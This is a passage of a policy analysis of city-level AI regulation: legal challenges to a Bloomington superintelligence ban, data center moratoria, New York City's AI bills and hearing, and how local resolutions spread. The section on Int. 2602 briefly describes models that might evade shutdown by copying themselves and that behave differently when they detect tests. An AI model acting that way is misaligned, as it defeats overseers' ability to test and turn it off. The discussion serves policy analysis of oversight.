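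National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from farms in other states, and the producers argued that California was in effect regulating those farms. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid, or nearly so, because of its practical effects elsewhere. The Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' case by 5-4. The justices split on how to apply Pike, but a majority thought courts could weigh burdens against benefits in at least some cases.

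Ross gives some support to a city that bans a remotely hosted model. The decision let California restrict how farmers in other states raise pigs for the California market, so a city may be able to restrict what an AI company sells to local customers. The company would answer that a pork seller knows where its product is delivered, while an online provider may not know whether a user is in the city. In American Libraries Association v. Pataki (1997), a federal judge accepted a similar argument against New York's law on indecent material online. Ross weakens that reasoning, and companies have become better at working out where users are. But it is harder to tell whether a user is in Bloomington or elsewhere in Monroe County than whether they are in Indiana or Illinois, particularly for free accounts with no billing address.

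The city's bigger weakness is the small local benefit, since the ban alone would do very little to protect residents from a superintelligence running elsewhere. But losing one small city's customers would also cost the company very little. The ban would be more legally vulnerable if hundreds of cities passed slightly different versions, as Rollo hoped, because companies could then show a real burden, while each city's ban would still do little to protect its own residents.

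### Vague definitions

A law can violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it's so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. Fred Cate came close to making this legal argument with his comparison to a ban on drugs that are "too strong."

The Supreme Court considered a somewhat similar ordinance in Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982). An Illinois village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A shop claimed it couldn't tell which of its pipes and clips this covered. The Court upheld the ordinance against a challenge to the law as a whole. It said courts tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because a business can study the rules and ask the authorities what they mean before it acts.

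An AI company could ask Bloomington what "superintelligence" means, but it might not get a useful answer, since Rollo thinks superintelligence does not exist yet and Cate thinks it may. The ordinance's promise of "complete enforcement discretion" could also hurt the city in court. Courts accept that officials routinely decide which violations to pursue, but a judge would be more troubled if officials were deciding what "superintelligence" means each time they chose a company to fine.

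A council can mostly avoid this problem by using a numerical threshold. SB 53 sets one for the amount of computing used to train a model, which the developer should know, and applies its strictest duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A city that copied the computing threshold would ban models that nobody considers superintelligent, possibly including ones its residents already use. California also requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify them. A city the size of Bloomington would find such reviews hard to carry out.

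The vagueness objection is stronger against penalties for residents than against penalties for developers, because a resident who uses a chatbot cannot measure it and has no legal department. The council's reported decision to exempt users therefore probably made the ordinance easier to defend.

### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment limits local governments as well as Congress, and AI companies would invoke it. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court treated computer code as speech but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A city would similarly argue that it objects to what a superintelligence can do, regardless of what the system writes.

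But the model in this example mainly produces text, so a ban would stop residents from asking it questions and reading the answers, including for research. Under the test in Corley, the city would need a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and could not burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing extinction is about as substantial as an interest can be. The weakest part of the city's case would be showing that its ban would help, which the test also requires.

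Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Companies could also argue that rules requiring them to publish safety plans are "compelled speech". Mondaq describes a possible challenge to the disclosure duties in New York's RAISE Act on this ground. The argument would matter more to a city that wanted developers to file reports than to one that imposed a flat ban, because a ban doesn't require anyone to say anything.

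### Oakland's nuclear-free zone

The closest precedent for a local ban on a technology of national importance is probably United States v. City of Oakland. In 1988, voters in Oakland, California, approved an ordinance that declared the city a nuclear-free zone, banned work on nuclear weapons there, and restricted the movement of nuclear materials through the city. The federal government sued in 1989, and a federal district judge struck down the ordinance the next year because it interfered with federal authority over defense and nuclear materials.

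Oakland had one advantage over the city in this example, because it was regulating work and traffic inside its own boundaries, but its ordinance was still invalid. The voters' approval didn't change that, since a local majority can't overrule federal law any more than a council can.

The AI case still differs in ways that help the city. The federal government controls the production of nuclear weapons and is their only lawful customer in the country, so banning the work effectively banned carrying out federal policy. Private companies develop advanced AI and mostly sell it to other businesses and the public. Congress had also regulated nuclear materials in detail for decades, but it has passed nothing similar for AI. Finally, Oakland was a decision by one district judge, which other courts can consider but don't have to follow.

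The Oakland case becomes much more relevant when the federal government is the customer. Bloomington is within commuting distance of the naval warfare center at Crane. If Bloomington's ban stopped a defense contractor in the city from using a model for Navy work, federal lawyers could make nearly the same argument they made in Oakland. A council could reduce this risk by exempting federal agencies and their contractors. The main clause of Bloomington's ordinance, which covers superintelligence "for any purpose", has no such exemption.

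The Constitution also leaves foreign policy to the federal government. Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions, which the President could tighten or relax. In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the state law was preempted because it interfered with the federal plan. The Court did not decide whether Massachusetts would have lost without the federal sanctions.

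A ban that applies equally to American and foreign models has little to do with foreign policy. A city would be much closer to Crosby if it banned only Chinese models, or if it kept a ban in place after the United States had agreed with other countries on different rules. Crosby also shows that purchasing rules are not completely safe, since the Massachusetts law struck down in that case only governed how the state spent its own money.

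### Why a resolution escapes almost all of this

A resolution that asks Congress for a moratorium does not require companies to do anything. It does not block a sale, define an offense or impose a fine, so it creates no burden on commerce for a court to weigh and no rule that could be too vague to follow. The California clause covers ordinances and other local laws, and a resolution that only states an opinion is neither. Bloomington's 2026 resolution did ask for international agreements, but asking the federal government to negotiate is different from adopting a local foreign policy.

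A council's resolution is also government speech, and the First Amendment's free speech clause does not restrict what a government says. The Supreme Court applied this principle to a city in Pleasant Grove City v. Summum (2009), which concerned monuments in a public park. A city may therefore say that AGI is dangerous without giving AI companies equal time. The principle is settled law, though no court seems to have applied it to a resolution on AI.

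People occasionally sue over resolutions. In 2006, San Francisco's supervisors passed one that condemned a Vatican directive against placing children for adoption with same-sex couples and urged a cardinal to withdraw it. A Catholic group sued, claiming official hostility to its religion. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, although a narrow majority of the judges thought the group was entitled to bring it. An AI company would have a weaker case, because the Constitution does not specially protect technology companies from official hostility.

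A council could still violate the First Amendment by attaching a threat to a resolution. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A letter to Congress doesn't raise that problem, but a resolution could if it urged local banks to stop serving an AI company because of what the company publishes and hinted at consequences for the banks' permits.

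State legislatures have more power over resolutions than federal courts do, because a city can't invoke the First Amendment against its own state. Indiana's limit on local elections already covers "an ordinance, a resolution, or an order". Indiana's legislature could probably pass a similar limit on resolutions about AI.

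## Binding local measures: data centers, purchasing and local business rules

Cities and counties have fairly secure powers over what people build on local land, what the local government buys, and how businesses treat local customers. In 2025 and 2026, councils considered using all of these powers on AI. Most of the resulting measures deal with electricity, jobs or privacy. A New York City bill comes closest to addressing the danger Bloomington's council described. It would require AI models to pass outside checks and have an off switch. A search of later news found no vote on it.

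### How a city halts data center construction

AI companies need very large data centers, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. A developer typically needs zoning approval and building permits from the city or county. The council can change the zoning rules, but that takes months of studies and hearings, and in some states a developer who files a complete application first keeps the right to build under the old rules. Announcing stricter rules may set off a rush of applications. A moratorium prevents this because the city stops taking or approving applications for a fixed period while it writes the new rules.

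State law usually limits how long the halt can last. In Washington State the limit is six months, or a year if the city has a work plan for studying the problem. The work plan rule probably helps explain why Seattle's council passed a study resolution alongside its one-year halt in June 2026. Washington councils can also impose a halt first and hold the public hearing within 60 days.

San Francisco's October 2026 halt runs for 45 days but can be extended. This matches California's planning law, which lets a council impose an emergency halt by a four-fifths vote if it finds an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. With further four-fifths votes, the council can extend the halt to about two years. Time limits also protect a city in court. In Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building halt did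 not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it was more suspicious of halts longer than a year.

A moratorium does not settle what the permanent rules should be, and Minneapolis officials were divided over them in November 2026. The city council passed an ordinance that would have allowed data centers only downtown and required a council vote on each project, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override Mayor Frey's vetoes* (2026). Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, objecting that last-minute changes had turned it into "a de facto ban" and arguing that the city needs a strong commercial tax base to pay for its social programs. The council's attempt to override him on November 20 failed with seven votes in favor and five against, two short of the nine it needed, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination*.

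The moratorium was due to end the next day. Council member Jason Chavez warned that it would then be "open season", and the council planned to return to the subject that afternoon. The deadline helped Frey because, without an agreement, the city would go back to its old rules. A council that wants strict permanent rules needs to pass them early enough to negotiate a second version if the first is vetoed.

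### What supporters of the halts were worried about

Seattle's halt began with a dispute over electricity. On April 10, 2026, news broke that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city's utility, about building five large data centers, which together would have used about a third as much electricity as the city uses now. More than 98,000 residents wrote to the council and the mayor asking for a pause, according to Common Dreams, and two of the companies dropped their plans during the campaign. The reporter belongs to the activist network behind the campaign, so her account of public opinion is partisan, though the council's 9-0 vote is consistent with it.

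About 50 people spoke in favor of the halt at the council meeting, citing climate change, water, the cost of living, surveillance, jobs lost to AI, and distrust of large technology companies. Ben Jones of the climate group 350 Seattle said that "people see data centers as the bridge to AI". So at least some supporters opposed AI as well as data centers. But the report of their comments doesn't mention anyone worrying that an AI system could escape human control.

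Voters elsewhere seem to have been concerned mainly with local effects. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes cites tracking reported by Tom's Hardware that found roughly 45 data center measures on local ballots in November 2026. About 33 restrictive measures passed, but the success rate is unknown because it's unclear how many of the 45 were restrictive. Landes says the voters were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and that treating their votes as support for a ban on superintelligence "misrepresents both".

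Landes is probably right about most of these votes. Judging how much concern about AI contributed would require knowing whether the same voters would have accepted another building that was just as loud and used just as much power, such as a metal smelter. If they would have refused the smelter too, the vote is weak evidence of concern about AI. The ballot results don't show what voters would have done, though Jones's remark suggests that the answer would be different in Seattle than in a rural county.

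Bloomington, Illinois, has also passed a data center moratorium. It is a different city from Bloomington, Indiana, so its vote is not evidence about support for Dave Rollo's resolution or his ban.

### Why a project may simply move

If Seattle refuses a company a permit for a data center to train a large model, the company can look for another place with enough power and a willing local government. Training requires a huge amount of electricity and cooling, but the data center doesn't need to be near Seattle because the finished model can be sent over the internet. The United States has more than 38,000 county, city and township governments, and some of them will want the tax revenue for the same reason Frey did.

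Near Seattle, the cities of Burien and Renton were considering their own halts, and activists wanted one for all of King County. These halts would close off the nearest alternative sites, but not those in other states. Common Dreams did not report whether the two companies that withdrew had found other sites.

However, a company that loses a site has to buy land, get permits and arrange a power supply again, which could take years. If enough of the places with spare power turned data centers away, companies would have less computing capacity than they wanted, and the training of larger models would slow down. This is the best argument that land use rules could reduce the risk from advanced AI, and it applies equally whether people support a halt because of their electricity bills or because they fear extinction.

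But the restrictions would have to spread much further. Thirty-three successful measures are fewer than one for every thousand local governments, although many of the others have no suitable site for a data center. A halt on new construction also leaves existing data centers running, and their owners can train new models in them. Zoning rules are an imprecise way to target advanced AI, since the same building could be used to train a dangerous system or to store people's photos.

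### What cities buy and how their staff use it

A city can refuse to use an AI product, or buy it only on certain conditions, without claiming power over the company that makes it. Many local governments relied on this when they wrote staff policies in 2023, and several later measures go further.

In April 2025, Austin's city council ordered a study of safeguards for AI, which the city was already using to help review permits, detect wildfires and direct nonemergency calls. The city manager had until October to report back, according to Moreno-Lozano. Under the resolution's "no displacement without consultation" policy, the city would have to consult workers and their union before using AI to eliminate jobs, but it wouldn't need the union's agreement.

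The Berkeley Rule is weaker, because it only encourages staff to consider its principles. An earlier version was apparently stronger. In January 2026 a council committee voted to make items 3 and 4 of the recommendation "less prescriptive", and the version on the March agenda had only two items. Most of the specific ideas in the accompanying memo are things the city "could" do, such as keeping a public register of its AI tools and sorting them by risk, from programs that summarize meetings to those that significantly affect residents' rights. The memo also suggests using an AI bot as an ombudsman for complaints about AI.

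Bartlett and Tregub discuss alignment, which is unusual in a local text about staff use of AI. They write that people can guide today's AI systems only in general terms and cannot precisely align them with human values, which is close to the premise of Bloomington's resolution. But in most of the memo, they call a tool "aligned" if it serves the city's strategic plan, for example by speeding up permits or helping to distribute housing aid fairly. A permit chatbot could meet that standard even if nobody knew how to control a much more capable model.

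In Portland, Oregon, Council President Jamie Dunphy proposed in October 2026 that the city stop using AI for a year while it writes rules into the city code. The city had approved Microsoft's Copilot assistant for its employees and elected officials earlier that year, but not for police personnel. On October 28, the day before Dunphy's announcement, the newspaper Street Roots reported that police and technology staff had attended at least eight meetings to evaluate and plan for possible police use.

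These details come from brianowendoff380627, a Substack writer who opposes the moratorium. The writer asks whether it would exempt investigations of child exploitation and human trafficking. The question is fair, since a blanket halt would apply to a detective's software as well as a clerk's. But the meetings about Copilot arguably help Dunphy's case, because even though evaluating a product isn't the same as using it, residents might reasonably want the council to set rules before the police department chooses its software.

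In November 2025, the New York City Council (2025) passed a package of binding rules on the city's own use of AI, which included an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The next month it passed Introduction (Int.) 1066, a bill creating a task force on how AI affects city employees, according to QNS's *Bills outlining civil service protections against artificial intelligence and discrimination* (2025). The task force would meet at least twice a year and give employees a formal way to describe their experience.

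Purchasing rules could in principle affect how companies develop advanced AI. For example, a city could buy only from developers that let independent experts test their most powerful models. One city's software budget is far too small to change how a leading company trains its models, but it would be harder for companies to ignore the same contract terms from hundreds of cities and states. This would be a more practical version of Rollo's plan for hundreds of identical bans, because each government would decide only how to spend its own money. As far as has been reported, the Austin and Portland measures include no such condition, and Berkeley's principles would not bind anyone.

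### New York questions the AI companies

On October 5, 2026, all 51 members of the New York City Council met as a single committee to question AI companies. The council had last met this way in 2022, according to *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026). It had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The first four companies sent other staff, including Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that probes the company's models for dangerous abilities, and Morgan Dwyer, who runs policy development at OpenAI, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and the city was pursuing legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

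The hearing gave the council answers under oath, which a resolution could not. Three former employees of AI companies also spoke. One, Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, told the council he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path.

Council Speaker Julie Menin asked each company to put a number on the risk of catastrophe. Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1% or 20%, because neither was remotely acceptable. KSAT reported that Menin called this "flippant at best". That seems a little harsh, since the council would have learned very little from a number Dwyer made up on the spot, and she did offer a standard. She said developers should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control.

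That standard resembles the condition in Bloomington's resolution, but a developer could conceivably meet it. Its weakness is that Dwyer did not propose anyone outside the company to judge the case. Menin also asked whether the companies had liability insurance for a catastrophe. According to EPIC, which also testified, none of their representatives could confirm that they did. This question was arguably more useful than the one about percentages because it concerns who would pay for the damage.

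### The ten New York bills

The council considered ten bills at the hearing. Their texts did not turn up in a search, but the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, discussed most of them by number in its written testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026). It objected to many of their provisions and supported a few. The fines and other details below come from Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* and, for deepfakes, from ABC Color's *El Concejo de Nueva York sienta a OpenAI, Google y Meta* (2026).

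| Bills | What they would do | The Chamber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Int. 2602 | Require outside validation, and apparently a human-operated shutdown mechanism, before a company sells or deploys an AI model in the city; fines of up to $25,000 per instance | Limit it to clearly defined high-risk uses |
| Int. 2599 and 2603 | Set rules for chatbots and disclosure | They could cover routine software and customer service |
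| Int. 2600 and 2605 | Let people sue over harm from foreseeable misuse; give people whose complaints lead to penalties 25% of the money | Opposed, because they could encourage speculative lawsuits |
| Int. 2601 and 504 | Require disclosure of some safety incidents, within 24 hours for city agencies; fine unauthorized deepfakes of officials and candidates up to $2,500 each | Allow time to check facts; target actual harm |
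| Probably Int. 2604, 2606 and 161 | Plan for AI emergencies; protect workers who report dangers | Generally supportive |

None of the ten is a resolution. The New York City Council had previously adopted a resolution on AI, which concerned the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act. The resolution's sponsor introduced it in July 2024, and a committee approved it 6-0 seventeen months later, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Resolution 499* (2024). So even a resolution with no opposition in committee can take a long time in a large city.

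Of these bills, Int. 2602 matters most for the danger Bloomington described. It avoids one problem with Rollo's ban because nobody would have to decide whether a model is a superintelligence. The company would have to get its model validated either way, and the review would cover performance, privacy, unequal effects on different groups, and safety. AI companies would also be much more reluctant to leave the New York market than Bloomington's.

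The size of the fine depends on what counts as an instance. A large developer would hardly notice $25,000 for each unapproved model. But if each customer counts as an instance, a company with 100,000 subscribers in the city could owe $2.5 billion. A company facing a fine that large would take the rule very seriously, and would probably go to court to argue that state or federal law overrides it.

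The shutdown requirement is probably less demanding than it sounds. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn the servers off. The people most worried about loss of control fear a system that would evade shutdown, for example by copying itself to other computers. To address this risk, a validator would have to test whether the model tends to resist being turned off, but Bloomington's council had already cited evidence that some models behave differently when they detect a test. The requirement could still be useful if validators had to check that the off switch works under realistic conditions, not just that it exists.

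The bill also applies only once a company markets, sells or deploys a model in New York, so a developer could train a dangerous model in another state and use it in its own offices without seeking approval. Bloomington's ordinance has the same gap.

Tomkowitz's most convincing objection is that some of the bills would require companies to meet standards that the city has yet to write. Companies can't prepare to meet them, and the council can't know how much protection it is voting for. He also argues that broad definitions of terms such as "AI model" could cover ordinary business software. The council could fix that by limiting Int. 2602 to the most capable models, which would also fit the bill more closely to the risk. His suggestion that the council reconsider whether it needs the bills, given New York State's new RAISE Act, is weaker, because the incident reports and risk summaries that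 the act requires are a weaker safeguard than outside approval.

### A rule on algorithms that New York did pass

Menin told Gioino that New York regulates "everything from barber shops to nail salons", so it makes little sense to leave AI mostly unregulated. The comparison works better for some uses of AI than others. An inspector can walk into a nail salon, but a chatbot's computers and the people who could explain how it works may all be in another state.

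On November 12, 2026, the council passed a bill by Menin that fits her comparison better. Int. 891-A bans surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data and algorithms to charge customers different prices for the same thing. According to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, the vote was 44-5. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which Menin once ran, can investigate complaints and fine a business up to $1,000 per violation, though qualifying small businesses can correct the problem first. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supported the bill, which would become law after 30 days if he neither signed nor vetoed it.

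*Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reported that Menin pushed back on arguments against the bill from companies like Uber. Violations may be hard to spot, since customers rarely see what other people pay, but investigators have found them by comparing prices. One investigation found that a large grocery delivery service charged individual customers prices that differed by as much as 23%. Another found that a television's price rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the customer pulled into the store's parking lot. City inspectors could make similar comparisons without access to the company's algorithm or having to decide how intelligent it was.

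## How local resolutions spread and reach higher governments

Dave Rollo's plan for Bloomington's AI measures depends on other councils copying them and on state or federal legislators then responding. The measures could spread without that response, because Congress can ignore them even if hundreds of towns adopt them.

### The campaign against the USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Act gave federal officials wider powers to tap phones, monitor email, collect library and medical records, and search homes without telling the occupants first. On January 7, 2002, Ann Arbor, a university city in Michigan, passed a resolution condemning the Act, according to the Mershon Center's *Symbolic Opposition to the USA Patriot Act*.

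Few councils followed in the first year. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Civil Rights Protection* counted at least 21 cities by January 2003. Adoption then sped up, and Bisbee became the 200th community to pass such a resolution that October, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's press release *Pro-Civil Liberties Local Government Resolutions Now Top 200*. By March 2005, almost 300 cities, 45 counties and four states had passed one, covering about 13.5% of the US population.

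*Civil Liberty in America* (Vasi and Strang, 2009) studied how these resolutions spread to some 400 local governments. It used event history analysis, which estimates, at each point in time, what made some of the places that had not yet acted more likely to act next. Cities with progressive profiles were markedly quicker to pass resolutions, especially early in the campaign, when there was also robust evidence that nearby cities influenced each other.

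Kazimierz Slomczynski, a sociologist at Ohio State University, studied a similar question using a much larger dataset of 25,000 municipalities. According to the Mershon Center, places were more likely to pass a resolution if they had large populations, many college graduates, or large minority populations, or if a majority voted for Al Gore in the 2000 presidential election.

A university city like Bloomington is therefore a likely place for a new resolution to start, and other college towns are probably the most likely to copy it. Even if ten of them did, that would be weak evidence that the resolution could pass outside college towns.

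The campaign against the Act spread well beyond college towns. Vasi and Strang attribute its success to "miscibility", the ability of groups with different beliefs and traditions to combine around one goal. Peace movement veterans started the campaign, but libertarians had their own reasons to join. Timothy Lynch of the libertarian Cato Institute said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Odd bedfellows fall in line* that left and right both "fear whoever is holding power will abuse their political opponents".

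A later study, *Brokerage, Miscibility, and the Spread of Contention* (2011), compared this campaign with local resolutions on peace. It describes a tradeoff in which a cause spreads fastest when organizers connect a few groups that already get along, but can't spread widely unless they also connect groups that don't. The civil liberties resolutions reached more municipalities and more states than the peace resolutions, mainly because their organizers had connected groups from opposite ends of the political spectrum.

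AI might also bring conservatives and liberals together locally, since both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence. But national figures can sign the same statement without their supporters working together in a town. The conservative site RedState attacked Bloomington's ban, and no conservative council is known to have taken up the cause.

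A city can also learn less from another city's AI resolution than from most local laws. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden 2008) examined antismoking policies in the 675 largest US cities and distinguished four ways that a policy spreads: learning from earlier adopters, economic competition with nearby cities, imitation of larger cities, and coercion by the state. A council considering a smoking ban can check whether restaurants in the next city lost customers, but an AI resolution produces no comparable results. Cities also don't risk losing business to their neighbors by passing one, and no state is pressing them to do so. That leaves imitation, which the study found to be the shortest-lived of the four.

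### Sample resolutions and the people behind them

Organizers made the PATRIOT Act resolutions easy to copy. In Northampton, Massachusetts, a group of residents held a community forum, circulated a petition, recruited local businesses and persuaded the city council president to sponsor a resolution. They then founded the Bill of Rights Defense Committee to help other towns do the same. Its website explained each step and supplied sample resolutions, petitions, press releases, fliers and answers to common questions, according to New Tactics in Human Rights' *Opposing Federal Legislation That Threatens Human Rights Through Education and Resources*.

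The ACLU's *Model Local Resolution to Protect Civil Liberties* was a template with a blank for the city's name. The Los Angeles Times' *New Breed of Patriots Speaking Up* reported that councils' resolutions varied with local concerns, but most demanded that the federal government reveal how it had used the USA Patriot Act locally.

The organizers' work makes the evidence on neighboring cities harder to interpret. If two nearby towns pass similar resolutions, the second council may have learned from the first, or the same volunteers may have attended both meetings. The difference matters a lot for Bloomington, though hardly at all for a campaigner, because Rollo can wait for his resolution to spread if councils copy each other unprompted. If they mostly respond to organizers, someone has to organize support for it elsewhere.

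Templates also make each resolution less informative. A member of Congress who receives 300 versions of one text can tell that the campaign is well organized, but not whether 300 councils studied the question. Resolutions carry more weight when they come from unexpected places. Alaska, Montana and Idaho, all fairly conservative states, passed resolutions about the Act, and Congress probably learned more from those than it would have from another one passed by a liberal college town.

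Many of the PATRIOT Act resolutions were partly binding. According to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, they generally barred the use of community resources to carry out parts of the Act. Because a city council can tell its own police what to do, Azulay contrasts these resolutions in *Resolutions as Resistance* with the antiwar resolutions of the same period, which she calls largely symbolic. Bloomington's 2026 AI resolution is closer to the antiwar resolutions because it gave an order only to the city clerk.

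### What Congress did with the PATRIOT Act

Sixteen of the Act's provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, which gave the campaign a specific vote to influence. That July, the House passed a bill to reauthorize the Act by 257 to 171. The Bill of Rights Defense Committee then counted the resolutions in each member's district. The ACLU's *Local Resolutions Support Reform* reports that the 171 opponents represented 301 communities with resolutions, or about 1.8 each, while the 257 supporters represented 85, or about 0.3 each.

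The Committee presented this as evidence that the resolutions had a "discernable impact". The ACLU's own writer was more careful, noting that representatives probably already share their constituents' values. This seriously weakens the comparison, because most of the opponents were Democrats, and Slomczynski had found that Gore voters made a resolution more likely. A liberal district could therefore produce both a resolution and a vote against the Act, even if the representative had never read the resolution. A better test would compare representatives of the same party from similar districts, some with resolutions and some without.

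Even a small effect could have changed the result of one vote. Before passing the bill, the House voted 218 to 209 against a motion to restore four-year expiry dates for the 16 provisions. The motion would have passed if five opponents had switched sides.

Congress took some notice of the resolutions. The ACLU said in October 2003 that the Senate Judiciary Committee had held oversight hearings on the Patriot Act "likely" in part because so many communities had passed resolutions, though the ACLU was promoting those resolutions and had an interest in crediting them. The Senate's debate on the final bill is firmer evidence, because a senator read out resolutions from eight state legislatures, according to Vote Smart's *USA Patriot Terrorism Prevention Reauthorization Act of 2005*. So at least some members of Congress found the resolutions useful, if mainly as support for a position they already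 held.

None of this stopped Congress from reauthorizing the Patriot Act. Only ten senators opposed it, and the House approved the final version 280 to 138 in March 2006, according to The Nation's *Patriot Act Politics*. Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. It cut back the collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but Edward Snowden's earlier disclosures about how the National Security Agency collected them are a much more obvious cause than resolutions passed a decade before. Some surveillance powers lapsed in 2020.

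### When city smoking laws led to state laws

The most careful evidence on whether local action influences higher governments comes from research on laws rather than nonbinding resolutions. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) examined whether city antismoking laws made a state more or less likely to pass its own. The study covered all 50 states and every city with more than 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000. It included limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs.

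City smoking laws could make a state law more or less likely. They can create a snowball effect if legislators see that the policy works and is popular. Restaurant owners who fear losing smokers to the next town may also ask for a single statewide rule. But city laws can also act as a pressure valve, because the people who care most about restricting smoking tend to live in the cities that act first, and they have less reason to lobby the state once they have won at home.

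The researchers estimated the chance that a state without a given law would adopt it in a given year. Once a state adopted the law, they dropped it from the data for that law. This left 2,256 observations, each for one state, one year and one kind of law. In simplified form, the model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × L + c × L × S + other factors

Here p is the chance of adoption that year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. L is the share of the state's population living in cities that already have the law, from 0 to 1. S is a feature of state politics, such as the legislature's professionalism, which reflects its members' pay, staffing and time in session. The other factors include neighboring states' laws, the tobacco industry's strength and the government's ideology. The effect of city laws is b + c × S, so if b is negative and c is positive, city laws make a state law less likely where S is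 low and more likely where S is high.

| Laws studied | Feature of state politics (S) | b | c | Where the effect turns positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | None | −0.68 | – | No clear effect |
| All three | Index of legislative professionalism | −4.54 | 14.03 | Above 0.32 |
| Government buildings | Legislators' salary, in thousands of dollars | −6.18 | 0.25 | About $25,000 |
| Restaurants | Legislators' salary, in thousands of dollars | −5.24 | 0.15 | About $35,000 |
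| Sales outside the pack | Influence of health groups (0, 1 or 2) | −8.17 | 4.83 | Only at 2, among the state's ten strongest lobbies |

The first row shows why a simple count of local laws can mislead. When the model included no features of state politics, city laws seemed to have no effect, because the states where they helped and the states where they hurt canceled out. The pressure valve clearly dominated in states scoring below 0.20 on the professionalism index, just over half of all states, while the snowball clearly dominated only in states above 0.52. The two effects roughly balanced in the remaining third or so.

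In a state that pays its legislators nothing and has no city laws restricting smoking in restaurants, the study estimates the yearly chance of a state law at about 4%, which is odds of 0.04 / 0.96, or 0.042. If cities with half the state's population then pass such laws, L rises from 0 to 0.5. The left side of the equation changes by 0.5 × −5.24 = −2.62, which multiplies the odds by about 0.073. The new odds are 0.003, so the yearly chance falls to about 0.3%. Over ten years, the chance of a state law drops from about 34% to about 3%.

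If the same state paid its legislators $70,000, the effect would be −5.24 + 0.15 × 70 = 5.26. Shipan and Volden found that in such a state the yearly chance would rise from under 2% to more than 16%. Coverage of half the population is an extreme case, since city restaurant laws covered about 7% of a state's population on average.

Legislators' salaries made no detectable difference to laws on selling cigarettes outside the pack, and the strength of health groups made a clear difference only to those laws. Other influences had more consistent effects than city laws did. For a state with four neighbors, each additional neighbor with a law raised the odds of adoption by 59%. After Congress threatened to withhold grants from states that let minors buy cigarettes, the odds of a law on sales outside the pack tripled.

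All of these city measures were binding, so they are limited evidence about AI resolutions. A smoking ban lets state legislators see how the policy works and gives some businesses a reason to want a statewide rule. A resolution does neither, so it should do less to encourage state action. It should also do less to reduce demand for state action, since residents who fear a catastrophe are no safer after the council votes. The most likely result is a small effect in either direction. A binding local ban could have more influence, but only if the city enforced it and others could see the results.

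Indiana has a part-time legislature, so if the smoking results apply to AI at all, they would not be encouraging for Rollo's strategy there. Persuading Congress to discuss AI risk might not help with the states either. When Congress discussed smoking, states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies became less likely to pass their own laws, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, a summary of a later study by McCann, Shipan and Volden. State legislators may have hoped Congress would deal with the problem for them.

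### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the best evidence for the idea that declarations alone can have a cumulative effect. Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. No city could carry out any part of this proposal, so local votes for it only expressed opinion.

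Forsberg's plan was to win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then the general public, and only then to enter electoral politics. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts didn't wait. They put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, a historian's largely favorable account, gives the numbers that followed:

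- In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for the freeze.
- That fall, it won in nine of the ten states and all but three of the 37 cities and counties that voted on it.
- By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and 71 county councils had endorsed it, as had one or both legislative houses in 23 states.

*The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) reports that more than eleven million Americans voted for the nuclear freeze that fall. It also describes the campaign's struggles in the South, where states made it hard to put a question on the ballot and many people worked for the military or its contractors. AI campaigners might face similar resistance in places that depend on AI companies. Bloomington's 2023 draft met some resistance from a university with AI research funding.

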